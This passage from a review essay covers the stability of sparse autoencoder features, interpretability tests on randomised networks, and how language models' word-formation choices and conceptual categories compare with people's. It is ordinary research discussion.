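None of this disagreement can come from the model, because the autoencoders in each comparison used the same hidden states. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the training problem, which has many solutions, each better than any close to it. We could still learn something about the model from the disagreement if autoencoders find some kinds of feature less consistently than others.

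Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 autoencoders for layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. That is much higher than the 42% for Pythia, but these autoencoders were half as large and the matching rule was looser.

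The unstable features are more often about written form. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from the texts that activated it, then counted words in the descriptions. The table covers features whose descriptions were reasonably accurate.

| Word in the description | Share of unstable features | Share of stable features |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
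| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "letter" | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |

A typical unstable feature responds to words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Most features for letters and substrings still recur, although less reliably than features for phrases. The percentages alone are misleading because the table has over six times as many stable features as unstable ones. The percentages correspond to roughly 740 stable and 400 unstable features with "substring" in the description, and about 240 stable and 110 unstable ones with "letter".

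The unstable features also matter less. They are active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues compensated by removing four times as many of them as stable features. GPT-2's predictions still worsened less than when the stable ones were removed.

Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same thing. The unstable features in one run span much the same part of the space as those in another, even though the individual directions differ. To test whether describing the same space with different directions could produce instability, they made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and autoencoders found these in nearly every run. The other twenty all lay in one plane, and features for them reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

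The explanation is plausible, but the artificial case is extreme. Its crowded features share 2 of 32 dimensions, whereas the unstable features in GPT-2 spread over about 60% of the model's dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues say that other causes may account for some of the instability.

They also partly solved the problem by pooling features from several runs, keeping the ones that recurred most often, and briefly training a new autoencoder built from them. It reconstructed the hidden states almost as well as an ordinary one, and its features were more stable.

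An autoencoder can learn stable features and still miss others. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four types of autoencoder they tested reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three, including the Matryoshka type, recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed the rare ones. If real models are similar, a feature's absence from an autoencoder's list is very weak evidence that the model lacks the category.

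For categories that researchers can define in advance, such as first letters, a probe gives more consistent results than an autoencoder. An ordinary linear probe has essentially one best solution, so refitting it on the same examples gives nearly the same direction. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, but Chanin and colleagues checked for this by removing the direction, and the model's answers changed. Their finding that Gemma uses a "starts with S" direction therefore doesn't depend on the autoencoder having a clean feature for it. These experiments don't show whether Gemma would use such a direction in the same way if it were retrained from a new seed. The best evidence on retraining is still the letter neurons in GPT-2.

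### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers usually judge a feature by whether someone can describe it and then predict when it will be active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to randomised networks, which should fail it. They replaced the learned numbers in Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random ones, then trained autoencoders on the models' activations. A language model described a sample of the features and then had to recognise tokens that activated them. In the larger models, its scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones.

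A second control suggests why. When Heap and colleagues kept a trained model's other weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, the scores fell almost to chance. In the random networks, a token had the same embedding each time, so the hidden states still carried information about the input token. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "ing" that is very easy to describe, even though the network has learned nothing about "ing".

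The random networks' features, however, tended to respond to only one token or a handful, in late layers as well as early ones, while the trained models' features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that a good interpretability score is useful but insufficient, and recommend that researchers routinely run the same test on a random network.

Recurrence is a better filter than interpretability scores. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and found that the share of stable features collapsed, even though many features still had high interpretability scores. Perhaps 16,384 features are too few to cover GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, so each run covers a different selection of them.

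Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with some of the parameters fixed at random values or held close to them, and compared these with fully trained ones. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's answers, while the fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. These small differences cast serious doubt on the scores, but less on the features, because the restricted autoencoders could still learn a good deal. Under the mildest restriction, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which leaves up to 36% of its squared length free to change.

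First-letter categories are fairly good evidence of a learned category. In a fully random network, the embeddings of "short", "sand" and "spelling" have nothing in common, so a direction found using some S-tokens could not pick out others. Kaushal and Mahowald's letter probes scored far lower on random embeddings than on GPT-J's. A feature that responds only to the token "ing" is much weaker evidence, since an autoencoder could find such a feature in an untrained network.

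## How models' categories are structured compared with people's

A unit can appear in every retrained model and still be organised differently from the matching category in people. For decades, psychologists have measured which members of a category people find typical and how people extend categories to new cases. Researchers have made many of the same measurements on language models, for word endings and for categories such as birds and furniture.

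### Choosing between "-ity" and "-ness"

English speakers turn adjectives into nouns by adding "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity", as in "availability", and those in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" are less predictable. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, used these endings to test whether GPT-J follows rules or compares new words with ones it has stored. Adjectives in "-able" and "-ish" can't settle this, because both methods give the same answer for them.

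Hofmann and colleagues generated 50 made-up adjectives for each of the four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive". None of the adjectives or their possible nouns occurred in the Pile, GPT-J's training data. They recorded which noun GPT-J gave the higher probability, using 12 prompts. They then fitted two models from psychology to the Pile and checked which predicted GPT-J's choices better.

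The rule model, called the Minimal Generalization Learner, starts from pairs such as "sensitive" and "sensitivity". It merges pairs that share sounds into increasingly general rules and scores each rule by how often it is right. For a new adjective, it applies the highest-scoring rule that fits.

The exemplar model, called the Generalized Context Model, has no rules. It stores the known adjectives with their nouns and compares a new adjective with all of them. In its standard form, the support that a new adjective $x$ gives to a suffix $k$ is

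$$S(x,k) = \sum_{w} n_{w,k}\; e^{-c\,d(x,w)}$$

where $w$ runs over the stored adjectives that take suffix $k$, $d(x,w)$ is how different $x$ is from $w$, and $c$ sets how quickly similarity falls off with difference. The model picks the suffix with the larger total. The weight $n_{w,k}$ can be 1 for every noun, so that the model counts distinct words, or it can be the number of times the noun occurs in the training text. Hofmann and colleagues tried both, and did the same for the rule model.

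The methods can disagree on the made-up adjective "pepulative". The best rule adds "-ity" after "-tive", so the rule model predicts "pepulativity" however it counts. The exemplar model also predicts "-ity" if it counts distinct words. For example, among nouns formed from adjectives ending in "-lative", 88 take "-ity" and 27 take "-ness".

Counting occurrences instead of distinct words reverses the result to "-ness", which GPT-J also chose. This happens because some of the adjectives closest to "pepulative" have very common nouns in "-ness". For example, the Pile contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times, so "manipulative" gives about 59 times as much support to "-ness" when the model counts occurrences, but supports both suffixes equally when it counts distinct words.

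The table shows how often each model's choice matched GPT-J's.

| Ending | Rules, distinct words | Rules, occurrences | Exemplars, distinct words | Exemplars, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The exemplar model that counts occurrences did best on both variable endings, but its lead over the rule model that counts occurrences was not significant for "-ive". A match of about 70% is also modest, since guessing would give 50%. These results favour exemplars but do not rule out a different kind of rule.

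### Stored nouns and rules

Hofmann and colleagues' second argument also covers the regular endings. If GPT-J formed nouns in "-ness" by rule, its confidence in a noun should not depend on how common the noun is, because a rule applies to every word in the same way. They took adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns, and measured how much more probable GPT-J made that noun than the missing one. The gap was larger for nouns that occur over 100 times than for those that occur 10 times or fewer. This held for every prompt and all ten endings they tested, including "-less" and "-ish". With one prompt, GPT-J even gave "turgeishity" and "prienishity" higher probabilities than the "-ness" forms, although the Pile has no noun in "-ishity" from which it could have copied the pattern.

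The frequency effect is good evidence that GPT-J has stored many of these nouns, but weaker evidence that it has no rule. Next-token training raises the probability of any string that appears often in the training data, so a frequent noun would get a boost even in a model that also had a rule. Hofmann and colleagues reject this combination because the rule theories they consider assume that people don't store regular forms, but a network with billions of parameters has room to store them as well as a rule. To settle the question, researchers would have to look for a part of GPT-J whose removal disrupts its choices for new adjectives but leaves its memory of familiar nouns intact.

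### Distinct words and occurrences

Earlier research had concluded that people favour patterns found in many different words, and that one very common word counts for little more than a rare one. To compare GPT-J with people directly, Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native English speakers to choose nouns for the same made-up adjectives. They also gave GPT-4 the same task. The table shows how often each matched the majority's choice.

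| Ending | Exemplars, distinct words | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 100% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| -ish | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| -ive | 76.0% | 63.2% | 44.0% |
| -ous | 64.0% | 50.3% | 40.0% |

The simple exemplar model was closer to people than either language model was. On the 100 adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous", it matched the majority 70 times when it counted distinct words and 61 times when it counted occurrences.

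The figures for these two endings need caution because the participants hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.10 for "-ive" and 0.05 for "-ous". Each adjective had only 11 judges, so many of the majorities might change with another 11. GPT-4's 42 matches out of 100 are not clearly different from guessing. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 relies on occurrences even more than GPT-J does, but the exemplar model, which counts occurrences, predicted only half of GPT-4's choices for "-ive", the same as chance, and 80% for "-ous".

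A test with real words provides more convincing evidence for the same point. People rate a rare word such as "precancellation" as fairly familiar because they know its parts. Hofmann and colleagues took 2,835 rare English words with existing familiarity ratings, of which 1,005 could be divided into a simpler word plus prefixes or suffixes. People found the divisible words more familiar on average. GPT-J gave these words slightly lower probabilities than the rest, in line with their slightly lower frequency in the Pile. Probability is an imperfect stand-in for familiarity, since a model can recognise a word's parts and still give the word a low probability. But the result suggests that GPT-J benefits less than people do from recognising a word's parts.

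### Later tests with made-up words

Repeating the whole comparison on a current model would require its training text, which few developers release. Later studies with made-up words test related abilities, with mixed results.

*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash on made-up adjectives that behave like "asleep", which English speakers don't put before a noun. The models identified at least 95% of these as restricted, and they sorted made-up verbs into two classes of meaning without error. But the study found that they do not "preempt". People are thought to learn that "the asleep child" is wrong through preemption, which means noticing that others always say something like "the child who is asleep" instead. So a model can classify a new word correctly when asked and still not use the class as people do.

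In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026), five transformer designs learned an irregular verb pattern and then applied it to 15 made-up verbs. People produced the expected stem 33% of the time. The transformers did so 43 to 49% of the time when 10% of their training verbs followed the pattern, and 32 to 42% when 90% did. A higher rate than people's is still a failure to match them, and oddly, the models extended the pattern less often when more of their training verbs followed it.

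The amount of training text seems to greatly affect how accurately models inflect words. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested people and models on made-up words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The models' accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complex its grammar is.

Models also seem to do more than compare a new word with its closest neighbours. Some word parts change with the sounds around them, as "a" becomes "an" before a vowel. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tested such choices in versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, using invented embeddings instead of invented spellings. These embeddings were about as far from the average of the relevant tokens as real ones are, but their cosine similarity to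 the nearest real token was only about 0.2, compared with about 0.7 for real tokens. Varying them step by step still produced a categorical switch in the models' preferred next token. A model that relied only on a few very similar stored items would have had little basis for choosing.

### Typical members and everyday names

For categories of things, most comparisons start with typicality. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. People also prefer a middle level of description, which Eleanor Rosch called the basic level in 1976. Someone who sees a dachshund will usually call it a dog, although "animal" and "dachshund" are also correct.

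Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, found the same preference in two open models that describe images, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and Molmo 7B-D. The models also reproduced experts' tendency to use more specific names. Sawyer and colleagues suggest that the models acquired these habits from human data. They are probably right, which limits what we can conclude from the result, since a model could learn which names people use in captions without organising its own categories around the basic level.

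Models have been less reliable at relating specific categories to general ones. Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf (2023), in *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 questions such as whether a sandal is a type of shoe, and gave BERT and T5 sentences to complete. The four models recognised 43 to 60% of these category memberships, compared with 96% for people. When GPT-4 accepted that something was true of a general category such as footwear, it accepted the same of a more specific one such as shoes only 73% of the time. These models are now old, and some failures may have come from odd entries in the dictionary that supplied the examples.

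Typicality is harder for models to match. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to pairs of Italian sentences, such as one calling a tumbler a type of glass and another calling a shot glass one. The models could often tell which kind came to people's minds more readily, but did worse for categories in which people had named many kinds. *Hey, guess what* (2026) found a similar weakness for events. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with people and 1 is perfect agreement, only one of 28 model configurations scored above 0.4 on both kinds of question about what is typical and atypical. That configuration, GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on, scored 0.43 and 0.51.

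### Compression against detail

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of internal categories. They digitised three classic studies from the 1970s, in which people rated 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. They then extracted vectors for these items from more than 40 open models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

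The study tested whether the models form the same groups as people by using k-means, which divides vectors into a chosen number of clusters so that each vector is close to the centre of its cluster. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with people's categories, the starting embeddings scored about 0.45 on average and the best layer of each model about 0.55. Model size hardly mattered in English. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, and the much older word2vec was competitive with recent models.

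The match was much weaker within categories. Shani and colleagues measured the similarity between each item's vector and its category's vector, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated these similarities with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The layers that best separated the categories correlated even less with people's ratings than the starting embeddings did.

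That result depends on a debatable measure. The similarity of "robin" to "bird" depends on how people use the two words, and "robin" is also a first name. A prototype theorist would care more about how close "robin" is to the average of all birds. Many items were also split into several tokens, averaging 1.65 to 2.35 tokens per item depending on the model, and Shani and colleagues averaged the vectors of the pieces. For starting embeddings, this averaging combines pieces that the model has not yet joined into a word. They report that neither the number of tokens nor the way a tokenizer splits the items correlates with their results, so splitting probably isn't the main explanation.

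Shani and colleagues propose that models compress their categories more than people do and lose detail as a result. They score a set of categories $C$ for a set of items $X$ with

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i \in c}\|e_i - \bar{e}_c\|^2$$

The first term is the number of bits that an item's category gives about the item's identity. Eight animals in two groups of four give $\log_2 8 - \log_2 4 = 1$ bit, whereas eight groups of one give 3 bits. The second term is the average squared distance between an item's vector $e_i$ and the centre $\bar{e}_c$ of its group. Larger groups reduce the first term and usually increase the second, so a low total means that the grouping is compact and puts similar items together. The models' clusters had lower totals than people's categories at every number of clusters tried. Shani and colleagues interpret this as a sign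 that models are biased towards statistical efficiency and people towards flexibility.

This interpretation has two problems. First, k-means searches for the grouping with the smallest squared distances, which are the second term of the score. People's categories don't come with vectors, so if their spread is measured in a model's own space, the model's clusters are likely to score lower whatever people's concepts are like. Second, a low total doesn't show a loss of detail, because keeping similar items together also lowers the total. The weak typicality correlation is better evidence of lost detail.

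People's categories can also be very efficient by a related measure. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky had models learn random systems of colour names from examples and pass them on over many rounds, as generations of speakers might. The systems became more efficient, as they do with people. But only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of near-optimal systems found in human languages, and other leading models settled on simpler ones. So people's colour names are efficient without being especially simple, while some models lose distinctions. This partly supports Shani and colleagues' account of models, but not their view that people's categories are inefficient.

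### Human-like structure from descriptions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, reached a much more favourable conclusion by extracting the vectors differently. They showed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 some solved examples, then gave it a description and asked for the matching word. Both "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" should produce "moon". They took each vector from the model's internal representation of the description, which it uses to predict the word, so ambiguous words such as "bat" caused no difficulty. With 24 examples, the model named 89% of the concepts correctly.

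Llama did more than look up descriptions. Xu and colleagues gave it the description they were about to test, paired with a wrong answer such as a random string. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong answer. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word. The relations among the representations also became stable. With 24 examples, the pattern of similarities correlated at 0.97 with the pattern from 120 different examples.

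These representations matched people's judgements far better than older word vectors did. Their correlation with people's ratings of how similar two words are in meaning was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText. In another test, people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. Llama's representations predicted the choice 52.4% of the time. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and because people disagree with each other, no predictor could be right more than about 67.7% of the time. Llama's representations therefore achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over guessing.

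The representations also captured graded properties. For example, a cheetah is near the top of the scale for speed among animals but nearer the middle for size. Across 52 category-property pairs, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82, compared with 0.95 between two halves of the human raters. The largest gaps in the odd-one-out test involved colour and texture. People blind from birth also differ from sighted people in what they know about colour, so some of this may be hard to learn from text.

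Xu and colleagues' evidence for unification and stability is strong, because different descriptions lead to the same word and the relations hold when the examples change. They did not show that the model uses these representations elsewhere, and they acknowledge that language models may not rely on them in ordinary text generation. Their task also calls for exactly the kind of representation they wanted to find. A model might group concepts very well when naming them without using the same structure in conversation.

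### Listing properties and rating them

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) used a freer task and found a large difference between people and models. They asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, what comes to mind for 293 abstract nouns such as "justice". In the original study, people had listed properties that researchers sorted into four kinds: sensory and motor experience, feelings and internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. Another model sorted the 21 models' answers in the same way, and checks by human coders barely changed the results.

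For each noun, the study compared the shares of the four kinds in people's answers and in each model's. No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. All the models produced more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, and their answers were more like each other's than like people's. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

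The comparison is slightly unfair to the models. The ceiling of 0.97 is for averages over groups of people, and a single person would presumably score lower. The people also responded to German words, while the models received English translations. But translation can't explain most of the gap, because a second study with different words gave nearly the same result, 0.33 for the best models compared with 0.91 for people.

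The same models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against a ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. So the models have much of the relevant information, but it has little influence on what they list.

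Chlapanis and colleagues also found traces of this information inside two small Gemma 3 models. They recorded sparse autoencoder features just before the models began to list properties. For most dimensions, the best feature's activity correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, though choosing the best of many features inflates these correlations somewhat. Setting such a feature to a high value in the smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, made it list more properties of the matching kind, by 14.7% for social properties and 9.4% for internal states. This is a clear case of information that is present in a model's hidden states during a task but affects the outcome less than one would expect.

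Models' word ratings aren't always close to people's. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 Mandarin speakers and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 words on ten dimensions. The researchers then used the ratings to predict how closely listeners' brain activity followed a storyteller's. Larger models were closer to people overall, but the differences remained largest for animacy, emotion and social content.

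### Emotions with sharper edges

A model can also match people on what a category is like on average but differ on how much its examples vary. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) tested this with 270 short situations for 15 emotions, such as guilt and pride. It asked 72 Americans and eight models to imagine being in each situation and feeling the named emotion, then rate the experience on 17 scales, including how pleasant it was and how much effort it required. The ratings turn each emotion into a cloud of points, one per situation.

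Every model's ratings differed more between emotions than people's did, and varied less within each emotion. A simple classifier identifying the emotion from the ratings reached an F1 score of 0.63 to 0.80 for the models and 0.26 for people. The recent GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the most distinct categories. The models also agreed with each other about each emotion more than random groups of people did.

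Some of the extra spread in people's ratings comes from the study's design. Each model rated all the situations, but each person rated only 30, so different people could have rated different situations for the same emotion, such as guilt. Differences between people then look like differences within the emotion. The contrast between models and people remained after controls for noise in the human ratings. It also remained, though it was smaller, when the models were no longer told which emotion they felt. A fuller test would compare each model with one person who had rated every situation.

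In checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 7B, the two differences arise at different times. Each emotion was already too uniform after the first stage of training, when the emotions were still less separate than they are for people. The separation grew most in the middle stage, which used a lot of text containing reasoning. Later training to make the model helpful changed little.

Other measures also show that models vary less than people. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen gave word associations for 490 cues. On a measure of how varied the answers to each cue are, people averaged 38.4 and the models 14.5, 6.8 and 1.4. Making the models' output more random did not bring any of them up to people's level. Part of this difference may again come from comparing one learner, asked a hundred times, with a hundred different people.

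### Why the measures disagree

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things under the same name. Shani and colleagues had an algorithm group items without giving it people's categories, and its groups matched those categories moderately well. Xu and colleagues started from people's categories, represented each by an average, and assigned new items to the nearest average, which was correct 91% of the time. A set of vectors can do well on the second test and less well on the first, because the items may also group in ways that people didn't use. Comparing items with stored examples gave Xu and colleagues similar accuracy, so their result doesn't distinguish between prototypes and exemplars.

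A correlation also doesn't measure how spread out the ratings are. Suppose people rate the effort in three situations involving guilt as 3, 6 and 9, and a model rates them 5.5, 6 and 6.5. The correlation is perfect, although the model's ratings cover only a sixth of the range. A study that reports correlations would correctly find full agreement here, and one that measures spread would correctly find a much narrower category.

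The contrast between ratings and lists in *The Grounding Gap* matters most for whether models have concepts, because the same models did both tasks. The ratings could satisfy someone who thinks a concept is a store of knowledge, but someone who thinks it is whatever a system uses when it thinks about a thing should give more weight to the lists. People do well by both standards, so psychologists rarely have to choose between them. The models' higher scores also come mostly from tasks that supply the relevant dimension or examples in advance, so they are better evidence of what a model can represent than of what it normally uses.

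### From whole words to letters and word parts

Most of these results concern meaning concepts and provide almost no evidence about form concepts. A model could place "lemon" exactly where people place it among fruits without representing that the word starts with L. The studies usually extract one vector for a whole word or description, after the model has combined the pieces or the researchers have averaged their vectors. So neither human-like relations among "lemon", "apple" and "plum" nor poor typicality scores show whether the pieces are concepts.

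The human standard also differs between the two kinds of category. People see penguins as marginal birds, so a model that does the same is being human-like. But starting with L has an exact definition, so a model that treats "llama" as a marginal L-word has made a mistake, and weak typicality structure would be a virtue in a letter category.

The suffix experiments are closer to the question about subwords. They suggest that GPT-J could extend "-ness" to new words by drawing on many stored nouns, without any single unit for the suffix. But Hofmann and colleagues measured only GPT-J's choices, not its hidden states, so a unit for "-ness" might still exist. Their results also don't justify the same conclusion about letters. Given the first-letter directions in its embeddings, GPT-J may have something like a general category for first letters and still rely on stored examples for suffixes.

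The finding that people count distinct words bears directly on subwords, because byte-pair encoding counts occurrences, as GPT-J apparently does. In the four-word corpus from the start, the tokenizer merges "e" and "s" first because "newest" and "widest" occur nine times between them. If it counted each distinct word once, five pairs of letters would tie at two. People readily extend an ending that appears in many different but rare words. A tokenizer is less likely to give such an ending its own token, and a model that generalises as GPT-J does will also give it less weight.
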